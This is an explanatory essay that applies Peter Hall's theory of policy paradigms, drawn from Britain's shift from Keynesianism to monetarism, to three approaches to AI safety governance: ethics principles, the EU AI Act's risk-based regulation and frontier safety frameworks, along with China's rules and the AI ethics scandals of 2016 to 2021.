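# How Paradigm Shifts Happen in AI Safety Governance

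## What a policy paradigm is, and three approaches to governing AI

AI safety governance is the set of laws, company policies, standards and public bodies meant to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. Since about 2016, governments and companies have tried three main approaches. They have published ethics principles, passed laws that regulate AI according to how risky each use is, and pressed the developers of the most capable models to write and follow safety plans. The approaches overlap in time and none has fully replaced the others, so it is not obvious whether governments and companies changed their thinking as they moved between them or just added new rules to old ones.

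In *Policy Paradigms, Social Learning, and the State*, the political scientist Peter Hall (1993) studied British economic policy between 1970 and 1989 to ask how governments learn. His answer relies on the concept of a policy paradigm, the framework of ideas that defines for policymakers what the problem is, which goals matter and which instruments can reach them. People who work inside a paradigm seldom notice it, and it is embedded in the terms they use to talk about their work. Hall thought it was influential precisely because they take so much of it for granted.

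### Goals, instruments and settings

Hall broke policy down into goals, the instruments that serve them, and the settings of those instruments. In his example, the goal is to relieve old people's financial problems, the instrument might be an old-age pension, and the setting is the level of the benefit.

A first-order change adjusts the settings of an existing policy instrument, as when a government raises the pension by a few pounds a week. A second-order change introduces a new instrument but keeps the same ranking of goals, as when a government decides that pensions work badly and starts paying old people's rent and heating bills. A third-order change alters goals, instruments and settings together. A government might conclude that the real problem is people's failure to save, rank private saving above the relief of poverty, and replace the pension with tax breaks on savings accounts.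 (The rent and savings account examples extend Hall's, which covers only the pension.) Hall equated third-order change with a paradigm shift.

Size is a poor guide here. Doubling every pension in the country would cost a fortune and still be a first-order change.

### What Hall took from Kuhn

The word paradigm and much of the explanation of how paradigms shift come from Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian who published *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* in 1962. Kuhn thought that most scientists spend most of their time on what he called normal science, solving puzzles within a theory they all accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* compares this to doing a crossword, where the solver expects an answer to exist and roughly knows how to find it. When a scientist fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the theory.

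A paradigm runs into trouble when scientists find anomalies, phenomena it had not prepared them to expect. A single anomaly rarely does much damage. For sixty years after Newton's original computation, his theory predicted only half the observed motion of the moon's perigee, the point where its orbit comes closest to the earth. A few people proposed changing the law of gravity, but nobody took them very seriously, and in 1750 the mathematician Alexis Clairaut showed that the error was in the mathematics used to apply the theory. When an anomaly persists somewhere important, scientists patch the theory, each in a different way, until they no longer quite agree on what the theory is. On Kuhn's reading of the history, even then they give up the paradigm only when they have another to replace it.

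Hall treated first- and second-order change as the policy version of normal science. He also took from Kuhn the idea that supporters of rival paradigms often cannot agree on what evidence would settle their dispute, because each side has its own account of how the world works. He concluded that the choice between policy paradigms is partly political and depends on who holds which office and what resources they command. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Kuhn rejected the view that social and political forces decide scientific disputes. He held that the deciding factors almost always lie within science, chiefly in how well the rival ideas solve puzzles. Finance ministers have no equivalent test for choosing between rival schools of economists.

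### From Keynes to monetarism in Britain

Hall expected a paradigm shift to begin with anomalies and attempts to stretch the old ideas to explain them. Policies would then fail, authority would shift, and paradigms would compete openly until one won and became part of how government works. His main test case was Britain's move from Keynesian to monetarist economic policy.

For most of the period after the Second World War, British governments followed the ideas of the economist John Maynard Keynes. They saw the private economy as unstable and used fiscal policy (taxes and public spending) to steady it and keep unemployment low. Monetarists disagreed about how the economy works, and therefore about most economic policy. They thought the private economy was stable and government intervention was harmful. In their view, inflation came from letting the money supply grow too fast. They also believed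 unemployment would settle at a "natural rate" that depended on the labour market, so the Treasury could not fix it by spending.

A policy anomaly is a development that the ruling paradigm did not predict and cannot explain. Keynesian policymakers relied on the Phillips curve, in which inflation falls as unemployment rises, so that a government could accept a bit more of one to get less of the other. In Britain in the 1970s, both rose. Bordo, Bush and Thomas (2025), in *Muddling Through or Tunnelling Through?*, put average inflation at 3.37 per cent in the 1960s and 11.53 per cent in the 1970s, and average unemployment at 2.74 and 4.59 per cent. Inflation peaked at around 25 per cent in the summer of 1975. Figures that a minister gave Parliament that July (Hansard, 1975) put unemployment lower but also rising, from an average of 1.6 per cent between 1951 and 1964 to 3 per cent between March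 1974 and June 1975.

British unemployment in 1972 and 1975 illustrates the difference between ordinary bad news and an anomaly. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Unemployment passed 1m*, the number of people out of work passed one million on 20 January 1972. This was alarming, but inflation was falling from its 1971 peak, and Edward Heath's Conservative government had the standard Keynesian remedy of pushing for growth. The number passed one million again on 14 July 1975, according to the Foundation. This time inflation was near its peak, and the usual remedy for unemployment threatened to make inflation worse.

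Governments responded by stretching the paradigm, making ad hoc additions to cover the anomaly at the cost of the paradigm's coherence. The most prominent were incomes policies, under which ministers set or negotiated limits on wage rises to hold down prices. Heath's government ran one in 1972–73 and its Labour successor ran another in 1975–77. Hall points out that part of the appeal of Keynesian management had been that a government could steer the whole economy without interfering in what particular firms and workers agreed between themselves. Incomes policies gave up that advantage, because ministers spent years negotiating pay with trade unions.

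Meanwhile the forecasts kept going wrong. In 1973 the government underestimated inflation and entered cost-of-living agreements that pushed it higher. In March 1974 the Treasury misjudged what higher oil prices would do to British business and endorsed a rise in company taxes, then had to offset it with emergency relief in the autumn. An attempt to lower the pound slightly in the spring of 1976 set off a run on the currency, and the government eventually borrowed from the International Monetary Fund and cut spending severely. That year the Labour prime minister, James Callaghan, told his party conference that a government could no longer spend its way out of a recession. Meredith (2013), in *The Oratory of James Callaghan*, credits the speech to Callaghan's son-in-law, Peter Jay, an economics journalist.

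These failures damaged the Treasury in particular. The locus of authority over a question is the people and bodies whose judgement policymakers treat as decisive. In economic management, the Treasury had held a near monopoly on this authority. By 1976 distrustful members of Parliament had forced the government to release details of the Treasury's secret economic model. In 1977 Callaghan overruled the Treasury in favour of the Bank of England on several key issues. An unusual number of officials left. There had been almost no expertise on economic policy outside government, but a market in it now developed as new research institutes opened, stockbrokers expanded their economics departments, and newspapers ran more economic commentary.

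Monetarism did well partly because it was the best-developed alternative and had substantial support among American economists. Its main rival, from a group of Cambridge economists, lost credibility when some of its core predictions failed in 1975–76. But politics mattered more. Margaret Thatcher and a few allies wanted to challenge the leaders of their own Conservative party and then Labour, and monetarism gave the right of the party new arguments for things it had long wanted, such as lower public spending and weaker unions. Hall accepts that they were also sincerely looking for a solution. The Conservatives won the election of May 1979. Hall thought the collapse of Labour's incomes policy the previous winter probably helped them more than any enthusiasm for monetarism, so voters may have brought in the new paradigm without much wanting it.

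The last stage, institutionalisation, builds a paradigm into laws, offices, budgets and routines so that it outlasts its first supporters. Thatcher filled the economic committees of the cabinet with monetarists and appointed an outside monetarist as chief economic adviser at the Treasury. Over time her government promoted civil servants who shared its views or would go along with them. By 1982 the routines and language of officials at the Treasury and the Bank of England had changed. Inflation had replaced unemployment as the chief concern, monetary policy had replaced fiscal policy as the main instrument, and the government had scrapped incomes policies and controls on moving money abroad.

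### Small changes that did not add up

Hall drew two conclusions from this history that bear on AI. The first is that ordinary adjustments did not accumulate into a shift. British officials changed policy instruments several times in these years. In 1971 the Bank of England replaced direct limits on bank lending with a system that relied mainly on interest rates. One measure of the money supply rose by 60 per cent in 1972–73, and the government brought direct limits back. In 1974–75 public spending was £4.9 billion higher than published plans and announced changes could explain, and Treasury officials introduced "cash limits", which set spending ceilings in pounds and replaced plans drawn up in volumes of goods and services. Both reforms were serious, but neither changed what the government was trying to achieve.

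The hardest case is 1976, when a Labour government formally adopted targets for money supply growth, the monetarists' favourite instrument. Hall does not date monetarist policy in Britain from then, as some analysts do, because Labour ministers still held themselves responsible for unemployment and still believed in incomes policies. They were at best "unbelieving monetarists". Under Thatcher, between 1981 and 1985, officials persuaded ministers to drop strict money targets, but fighting inflation remained the top priority. A government can evidently adopt a rival paradigm's instruments, or drop some of its own paradigm's, without changing paradigms.

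Hall's own narrative complicates this. He links the after-effects of the 1971 lending reform to Labour's later trouble selling government debt, which further weakened Keynesian policy. So second-order changes did not add up to a paradigm shift, but one failed reform still helped cause it.

The other conclusion is that politicians and the press led the shift to monetarism, and the government's own experts mostly did not follow. Journalists such as William Rees-Mogg and Samuel Brittan and politicians such as Thatcher and Keith Joseph made the case for it, while the vast majority of government economists were about as Keynesian in 1979 as they had been in 1970. Hall had picked a setting where official experts should have been at their strongest, because the subject was highly technical and the country's civil service was closed and hierarchical. That makes the result more telling than it would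 be in a field like transport policy, though it is still one case in one country.

The winning paradigm was not necessarily correct. Hall notes that governments, like children, can learn the wrong lessons. Bordo and colleagues argue that changes in fiscal policy did as much to bring British inflation under control as the monetary reforms usually credited, and they note that the link between inflation and the broad money supply weakened in the 1980s. But a coherent paradigm does give a government a reason to keep its policies under pressure. Heath was elected in 1970 on promises much like Thatcher's, but with no economic theory behind them, and he returned to the Keynesian remedy when unemployment rose. Thatcher came under the same pressure in a recession but did not return to Keynesian policy.

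Other scholars think Hall made shifts sound too clean. Pemberton and Oliver's *Learning and change in 20th-century British economic policy* allows for paradigms that fail without being wholly replaced, and Carstensen's *Of paradigms and power* describes gradual change within a paradigm. Hall did not expect every policy field to have a full paradigm. He thought paradigms were most likely in technical fields, and most powerful where experts or long-serving administrators run policy. AI is technical, but many of the public offices that deal with it are only a few years old, so the ideas behind AI policy may well be looser than those that guided the British Treasury.

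### Why change comes when it does

Hall says more about how ideas change than about when governments act. To explain timing, researchers usually turn to the multiple streams model, which the political scientist John Kingdon published in 1984. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis*, problems, solutions and politics are separate streams, and major change needs all three to meet. Attention to a problem can jump after a focusing event (a sudden, visible event such as a disaster), but it tends to fade unless the event confirms an existing worry. Solutions take much longer, as specialists circulate and trim an idea for years until it looks workable and affordable. The motive to act comes from politics, often through a new government or a swing in public mood. When a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide, a policy window opens, usually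 briefly, and most windows close before anyone uses them. The people who use them are called policy entrepreneurs, and they keep a favourite solution ready while they wait for a problem to attach it to. Britain's cash limits fit this model well, because officials had devised the system before Labour took office and offered it to the chancellor once spending was out of control. The model is very popular, but it is easy to find a "window" after the fact. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, also report a common complaint that researchers use the model's terms without defining them consistently.

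### Three approaches to governing AI

Ethics principles are non-binding statements of values, such as fairness and transparency, that AI should respect. Their proponents believe that people who build and use AI may neglect values that most of society shares, and that stating those values clearly, with prestigious backing, will improve what they do. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles. Forty-two countries signed up, including six non-members. Under the principles, AI should be fair, transparent, robust and accountable, but there is no penalty for violating them.

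Risk-based regulation sets duties for an AI system according to how risky its use is. The leading example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and imposes strict duties on high-risk ones, such as sorting job applications. It leaves most other uses largely alone. A company that used much the same software to filter spam and to rank job candidates would face heavy obligations only for the ranking. A regulator therefore has to know what a system is for before deciding how to treat it.

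Frontier safety frameworks treat the model itself as the source of danger. A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, so it has no single intended use. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published plan linking dangerous capabilities to tests, safeguards and decisions about training or release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, borrowing the idea of graded safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If tests showed that a model could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic committed to putting stronger safeguards in place before releasing it, and to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind the model's capabilities. No law required any of this in 2023, and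 Anthropic set its own thresholds and ran the tests itself.

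## How to tell a paradigm shift from an ordinary change of policy

Hall's theory gives five questions to ask about any change in AI policy. What do policymakers think the problem is? Which goals do they put first? Which instruments do they use? How have they set those instruments? Whose judgement do they treat as decisive?

A change is first-order if only the settings of the policy instruments differ before and after it, and second-order if the instruments themselves also differ. It is third-order, and therefore a paradigm shift, if the understanding of the problem and the goals change as well.

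Hall expected authority to move before a paradigm shift, because politicians who get conflicting advice from experts have to decide whom to believe, but he did not make this part of the definition. A change in authority is still worth checking for, because outsiders can usually see a new office or chief adviser long before they can tell whether officials have changed their minds.

| | Ethics principles | Risk-based regulation | Frontier safety frameworks |
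|---|---|---|---|
| **What is the problem?** | People who build and use AI may neglect widely shared values | Some uses of AI threaten people's safety or rights | A very capable model can be dangerous whatever its intended use |
| **Which goals rank first?** | Fairness, transparency, accountability | Protecting safety and fundamental rights in each use | Preventing catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon |
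| **Which instruments?** | Non-binding statements and public endorsements | Bans, legal duties and fines | Tests for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, pauses in training or release |
| **How are they set?** | The wording of the values and the list of signatories | The list of high-risk uses, the deadlines, the size of fines | The capability thresholds and the strength of the safeguards |
| **Who has authority?** | Expert groups and the institutions that endorse their work | Lawmakers, regulators and standards bodies | At first, the developers' own researchers |

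The approaches differ most in how they define the problem. A government that replaced one column's approach with another's would have changed paradigm, but most actual changes are much smaller.

### A postponed deadline

Under the AI Act as the EU passed it in 2024, the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, would have applied from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed these duties to 2 December 2027. The duties on AI that forms part of a product with its own safety rules were postponed by a year, to August 2028.

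One reason was that the technical standards were not ready. A company that follows the official standards can presume it complies with the Act, so without them it has to work out for itself what the law requires. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies to write them. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date.

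On the five questions, the postponement is a first-order change. The problem is still harmful uses of AI and the instruments are still legal duties on providers, but the date has changed. On goals, the European Commission promised easier implementation with the same benefits for society and safety in *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026). A government's assurance that its goals have not changed is weak evidence, and a complaint from a critic who wanted them to change is better evidence. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and complains that the changes were "more cosmetic than real". Raposo wanted the EU to rethink its approach and concluded that it had only given itself more time.

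The rest of the amending law is harder to classify. It bans "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of people. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it also expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator. The Act already banned some practices, so adding another is a change of setting, but strengthening the AI Office moves a little authority to Brussels. The test is therefore safer to apply to each provision than to a whole law.

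The postponement would matter much more if it reflected a change of goals. The Commission presented the amendments as part of a programme to make Europe more competitive, and competitiveness could come to outrank safety and rights. A single delay, especially one with a practical reason, cannot show whether that has happened. But a government that postpones the same duties every time they fall due has in effect dropped them, so it matters whether these duties are postponed again as December 2027 approaches.

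### Does AI policy have a paradigm to shift?

Hall thought that, besides economic policy, arms control, environmental regulation and energy were likely to have full paradigms. In other fields, he warned, the web of ideas might be looser and change more often. He also thought a metaphor, such as the "war on drugs", could organise a good deal of policy. Talk of an AI "race" between countries probably works similarly. It lets people treat speed as a goal and caution as a disadvantage without having to defend a theory of why.

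In a field like that, the answers to the five questions could change every few years without meaning much. A change is stronger evidence of a paradigm shift if officials had long held the old answers and built their routines around them.

Wilder and Howlett (2013), in *The Politics of Policy Anomalies*, make the deeper objection that Hall's categories combine things that can change separately. "Goals" covers both the broad aims of a society and the specific objectives of a programme. They would divide policy into four parts: abstract goals, programme objectives, instruments and settings. In AI policy, the abstract goal might be to keep the public safe, and the objective to stop chatbots from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The instrument might be a test before release, and the setting the score at which extra safeguards become compulsory. If a government decided to concentrate instead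 on stopping AI from breaking into computer networks, that would be more than a new instrument but hardly a new paradigm, and Hall's scheme has no obvious place for it.

Wilder and Howlett also doubt that paradigms exclude one another. They point to studies, including research on Australian health care, that found two paradigms working side by side or merging. Hall followed Kuhn in treating rival paradigms as incommensurable, or lacking a common measure, and likened a paradigm to a gestalt, a pattern that people take in as a whole. If that is right, policymakers should have trouble holding parts of two paradigms at once.

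They also object to Hall's view that authority has to pass to new people, usually after an outside shock, before a paradigm can change. Change can come from inside an organisation too. Baumgartner (2012), in *Discrediting the Status Quo*, gives the example of the antitrust division of the US Department of Justice, which started hiring more economists and fewer lawyers in the early 1970s. By Ronald Reagan's first term, these economists held influential posts, and they changed policy to fit their own view of competition. Even here Reagan's election helped, because his appointees supported the economists.

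Wilder and Howlett's alternative is bricolage, a French word for making things from whatever is available. On this view, policymakers combine old and new ideas, and the result can be inconsistent as long as it meets political needs. People can also interpret the same anomaly differently. If a chatbot helped someone carry out a serious attack, some people would blame the threshold for safeguards, some would blame the tests, and others would say that nobody should have released the model. The size of the policy change depends on who wins that argument, and well-placed officials and politicians act as gatekeepers who can steer it towards the policies they already prefer.

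This is probably closer than Hall's account to how people write laws. But a theory that allows any mixture of old and new, in any order, rules out very little. Hall makes claims that could turn out false, such as that small adjustments do not add up to a paradigm shift. Wilder and Howlett's paper is also mostly conceptual. It uses a study of education reform in the Baltic region as an illustration and does not test the theory on a new case.

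### Partial shifts in Britain

Better evidence comes from Oliver and Pemberton, who studied the same subject as Hall. They covered about seventy years to his twenty and found changes that fit none of his three orders.

The clearest example is from the 1960s. British officials were worried about inflation, the economy's swings between expansion and restraint, and slow growth compared with other countries. In 1961–62 the government adopted a target of 4 per cent annual growth and set up a National Economic Development Council to plan how to reach it. The government also took the first steps towards a permanent voluntary incomes policy and began to plan its own spending over longer periods. Both main parties supported the new approach. Anyone who had asked the five questions in 1962 would probably have concluded that this was a paradigm shift.

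The change did not last. The Treasury depended on other ministries, employers and trade unions to carry out the plans, and many of them resisted. Growth did not speed up. When the government had to defend the pound in a currency crisis in 1966, it dropped the growth target and the planning. But it kept incomes policies and the Council, so Keynesian policy survived in an altered form known as "Keynesian-plus". Because a change can be reversed like this, it is worth asking the questions again some years later, preferably after a crisis or a change of government.

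Oliver and Pemberton revised Hall's sequence to allow for this. In their version, a paradigm becomes stable again if small adjustments deal with the anomaly. If the adjustments fail, authority becomes fragmented and officials look outside government for ideas. Ministers may then adopt a new framework, but they still have to overcome opposition to build it into institutions. If they can't, officials keep the parts of it they can use and go back to experimenting within the old paradigm. A government can therefore learn a new way of thinking without changing its policy to match.

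Keynesian policy arrived in a similar way, but this time the new framework replaced the old one. By the end of the 1930s the Treasury had begun to manage demand, as Keynes advised, but still believed in balanced budgets. Then the war brought Keynes and other economists into government. The 1941 budget used their methods to control inflation, and in 1944 the government committed itself to a "high and stable level of employment". The dispute was among officials and advisers, and no election decided it.

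That is a problem for Hall's emphasis on party politics, though not for his emphasis on shocks. Oliver and Pemberton concluded that paradigms can change from within, but that a complete shift needs an outside shock that destroys confidence in the old framework. Wilder and Howlett cite their work only for the first of these findings.

Oliver and Pemberton also disagree with Hall about the 1980s, when Margaret Thatcher's government gave up strict targets for the money supply. Hall counted this as a change of instrument. They think policy had moved away from its monetarist goals and become something broader, which they call neoliberal. The two sides disagree about whether controlling the money supply had been an end or a means. To settle that using the five questions, someone has to judge what officials were really trying to do.

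### What budgets show about large and small changes

Baumgartner doubts that the three orders are different kinds of change. He and Bryan Jones developed the theory of punctuated equilibrium, which holds that policy changes little for long periods and occasionally changes sharply.

His evidence is the US federal budget. He calculated how much each of about sixty categories of spending rose or fell every year from 1947 to 2008, which gave him almost 4,000 observations, and plotted how often changes of each size occurred. The plot had a tall, narrow peak, with the great majority of changes between a 5 per cent cut and a 15 per cent rise. It also had "fat tails", meaning far more extreme changes than a bell curve would produce. If budgets simply responded to many small, independent influences, the plot should look roughly like a bell curve, with plenty of moderate changes and almost no extreme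 ones. Baumgartner grouped the largest increases together at 150 per cent to keep the graph readable.

Statisticians measure this shape with kurtosis:

$$\kappa=\frac{E[(x-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Here *x* is the change in a budget, *μ* is the average change, *σ* is the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) and *E* means "the average of". Raising each distance from the average to the fourth power gives extreme values a lot of weight. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3.

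Suppose a government has 100 programmes. In one year 98 budgets stay the same, one rises by 50 per cent and one falls by 50 per cent. The average change is zero, the standard deviation is about 7 per cent and the kurtosis is 50. In another year half the budgets rise by 7 per cent and half fall by 7 per cent. The average and the standard deviation are almost the same, but the kurtosis is only 1. Changes in federal budgets look more like the first year, although they are much less extreme.

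Baumgartner found a similar shape when he grouped the same spending into 17 larger categories, and again in the whole federal budget back to 1791. When war broke out in 1812, for example, total spending rose from $134 million to $332 million in one year, in 2010 dollars. Since the pattern appears at every scale, he suggests that a single process may produce it. People who defend existing policy usually win, because they can call almost any proposal a risky scheme. Occasionally something discredits the existing policy so badly that this argument stops working, and a large change can get through. On this view, first-order and third-order change differ only in degree.

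The budget figures cannot establish that by themselves. Baumgartner's three levels are sizes of spending category and do not correspond to Hall's three orders. A percentage also does not show whether anyone's goals changed. Doubling every pension, for example, would still be a first-order change. Two separate processes could produce the same graph, with routine adjustments forming the peak and rare paradigm shifts forming some of the tails. Baumgartner claims only that a single process is possible. But the figures do show that sudden jumps are a regular feature of American government, so a jump in AI policy is not by itself a sign of a paradigm shift.

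He also cautions that policymakers who lose credibility sometimes stay in charge because nobody else is ready to take over. At other times, the rivals who want their jobs have much the same ideas. Putting new people in charge of AI policy may therefore change very little.

### Replacements or layers?

Ethics principles, risk-based regulation and frontier safety frameworks all remain in use, which makes it hard to say that one replaced another. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) points out that the AI Act even takes its definition of an AI system from the OECD's principles. The Act regulates AI systems according to risk, and lawmakers kept that scheme when they added rules for general-purpose models based on the models' capabilities.

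Political scientists use the term "layering" for adding new rules on top of old ones without replacing them. Layering is a strong objection to the claim that AI governance has already gone through two clean paradigm shifts. Keynesians and monetarists wanted to use the same budget and the same interest rates for different purposes, so one side had to lose. Approaches to AI governance can coexist, since a company can sign a statement of values, comply with a law on high-risk uses and publish a frontier safety framework at the same time.

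Still, layers can coexist for years because nothing forces anyone to choose between them. Suppose a company sells a model only to help programmers write code. The company has honoured its ethics principles, and this use is not high-risk under the AI Act. Then tests show that the model could also help an amateur attack a power grid. This is a very good reason to hold the model back, but mainly to someone who considers capabilities as well as values and intended uses. How regulators and companies respond to such a case is better evidence of their paradigm than the number of documents in force.

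Britain also layered its policy in 1976, when a Labour government under pressure from the financial markets added monetarist targets to a Keynesian policy. Hall places the sharpest break after the 1979 election, when the ranking of goals changed too. Layering describes the rules for AI well, but it doesn't show whether the people who apply those rules have changed their minds about which ones matter most.

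### China's rules on algorithms and synthetic content

The order of the three approaches may also be specific to Western governments. Chinese expert bodies published AI ethics principles in 2019, the same year as the OECD. Chun and colleagues describe how the government then made binding rules for one area at a time, rather than passing one general law with levels of risk. It started with data privacy in November 2021 and recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see online, in March 2022. Rules on generative AI followed in January and August 2023. All of these came before the AI Act entered into force in August 2024.

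China's rules on synthetic content are a good test because they were issued five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The rules, dated 25 November 2022, covered "deep synthesis", China's term for technology that generates or alters content such as images and speech. They required providers to tell users when content was synthetic and to label it clearly. China adopted new measures on generative AI in May 2023, and they took effect that August. *"The Chicken Or The Egg" Of AI Regulation* (Neuillé, 2025) treats this as a case of rules going out of date almost at once, including their vocabulary, since hardly anyone outside specialist circles says "deep synthesis".

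The change looks modest on the five questions, though. The Cyberspace Administration of China was the regulator both times, and it still imposed binding duties on the companies that provide the services. Chun and colleagues describe the broader aims of Chinese AI policy as keeping AI in line with "core socialist values" and addressing issues such as transparency and workers' rights. Nothing in their account or Neuillé's suggests that ChatGPT changed the priority given to each. This was probably a second-order change at most. ChatGPT made Chinese officials revise their rules quickly, but the revisions fitted their existing approach.

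China also lacks one of the main parts of Hall's explanation, an opposition party that can adopt a rival paradigm and win an election with it. Chun and colleagues report that mid-level officials, academics, companies and think tanks all help shape the rules, so any shift would have to come through arguments among people like these and the leaders they advise. That is closer to how Keynesian ideas entered the British Treasury in the 1940s than to how monetarism did in 1979. China's State Council has also announced plans for a general AI law. The law would be a new instrument, but it would be a paradigm shift only if the government's goals changed with it.

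## How anomalies weakened reliance on ethics principles, 2016 to 2021

In 2018 the European Commission resisted calls for a law on AI and asked a group of experts to write voluntary ethics guidelines. In April 2021 it proposed a binding law. Hall's theory is a reason to look for anomalies between those dates. Each of the many AI scandals in those years counts as an anomaly only if it contradicted something that supporters of ethics principles believed.

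### The spread of principles

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents that set out ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88 per cent of which appeared after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. More than a third came from the United States or Britain. African and South American countries were represented only through international bodies.

No single principle appeared in all 84 documents. Transparency appeared in 73, justice and fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Organisations also agreed less than these counts suggest. Those that called for transparency disagreed about whether to disclose the source code, the data, the system's limitations or simply the fact that somebody was using AI. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly preferred technical solutions.

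Jessica Fjeld, who led a similar project at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020), recalled that in early 2018 she seemed to hear about new AI principles "every other day". Her team compared 36 prominent documents and sorted their contents into eight themes. Fairness appeared in all 36, probably because the team had picked well-known documents and defined its themes broadly.

The most important document for European law came from the Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which had 52 members, about half of them from industry. The group received more than 500 comments on a first draft and presented its final text in April 2019. That text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), lists seven requirements that AI systems should meet, from human oversight to environmental well-being. The OECD adopted its principles the following month, and the G20 group of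 large economies drew on them in June. In November 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics. By then some governments had stopped relying on principles alone, and the Commission had already proposed its law.

Supporters of ethics principles expected organisations that adopted them to behave better. They therefore had to explain cases where a company adopted principles and its conduct did not improve, but they could respond to misconduct at an organisation that had never adopted any by saying that it should have.

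### Four scandals

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a personality quiz and used it for political advertising. Facebook had found out in 2015, told the firm to delete the data and accepted its assurance that it had. In *The European Union's AI Act*, Smuha and Yeung consider this scandal particularly important in hardening public attitudes to AI. Smuha coordinated the expert group until July 2019, and Yeung was one of its members. Members of the European Parliament questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in May 2018 and passed a resolution on the affair that October.

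But the firm collected the data before most AI principles existed, so the scandal could not show that those principles had failed. It also did not lead the Commission to legislate on AI. The Commission had begun recruiting its expert group about a week before the story broke, and it kept to that plan. Europe's new data protection law, the GDPR, was about to take effect, and Smuha and Yeung explain that treating it as already outdated was politically unacceptable. Technology companies tried to calm the public by publishing codes of ethics, so in the short run the scandal probably helped principles spread.

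Google's ethics council is a more direct test, because Google had published AI principles in June 2018. In March 2019 it appointed eight outsiders to advise on how to apply them. More than two thousand employees objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Google dissolved the council a little over a week after announcing it. Supporters of principles would have expected outside advisers to help a company turn its values into decisions, but the council ended too soon to show whether they were right, and they could blame the choice of members. The episode embarrassed Google, but there is little sign that it influenced lawmakers.

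The case of Timnit Gebru is harder for them to explain. Gebru co-led Google's AI ethics team, and in 2020 she wrote a paper with colleagues on the dangers of large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots. Google, which said the paper ignored relevant research, asked her to withdraw it or remove its employees' names. She set conditions for staying, and in December Google told her it accepted her resignation. Gebru said Google had fired her. If her account is right, the case is an anomaly, because a company with published principles and specialist staff to apply them still suppressed criticism of a technology it wanted to sell. A group of Democrats in Congress wrote to Google about the case that month, but Congress passed no law in response.

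The Dutch childcare benefits affair did by far the most damage. Over more than a decade, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. For part of that time, it used a risk-scoring model in which Dutch citizenship was a factor. A parliamentary committee condemned the authorities in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month. Software was only part of the cause, since officials also applied a rule that could make parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small error. Most of the harm came before the Netherlands signed the OECD principles in 2019. The tax authority was already subject to privacy and discrimination laws, so the affair was at least as much evidence that the law was poorly enforced as that voluntary ethics principles were inadequate.

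Ursula von der Leyen promised a European law on AI in July 2019, shortly before becoming president of the Commission. Gebru left Google and the Dutch inquiry reported more than a year later, so neither event can have caused the decision to legislate, although both may have made the law easier to defend later. The Commission did not name any of the four episodes when it set out its reasons for the law in 2021.

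Commission officials did collect less famous cases during the preparations, such as SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud that a court had found too opaque and too intrusive. They also noted that the British Home Office had stopped using an algorithm to sort visa applications after accusations that it discriminated by nationality. In both cases a public body had used software to make judgements about people who could hardly see how it worked. A voluntary code would have done little for them, because they had no way to find out whether anyone was following it.

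### Evidence that codes do not change conduct

The better argument against relying on principles came from research on other professions. AI principles looked similar to those of medical ethics, which doctors had used with some success. In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) argued that this resemblance was misleading because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

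Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and companies owe their main duties to shareholders. The medical profession also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, often after terrible failures. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, for example, followed the Nazis' experiments on human beings. Doctors can use tested methods, such as ethics committees, to turn general principles into decisions about particular cases. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose the licence to practise. Most software developers need no licence, so expulsion from a professional association does not stop them working.

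Mittelstadt thought the wide agreement on principles was partly an illusion. Philosophers call "fairness" and "dignity" essentially contested concepts because reasonable people interpret them differently depending on their political and moral views. Two developers of hiring software could both commit to fairness, but one might try to select men and women at equal rates while the other tried to apply the same standard to every candidate. They would discover their disagreement only when they had to build the software.

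He also reported a study which found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the day-to-day decisions of software engineers and students. A review that pooled results across professions found that merely having a code had no detectable effect on unethical behaviour. Codes worked only when organisations enforced them and made them part of their culture. These findings contradict the assumption behind ethics principles far more directly than Cambridge Analytica did.

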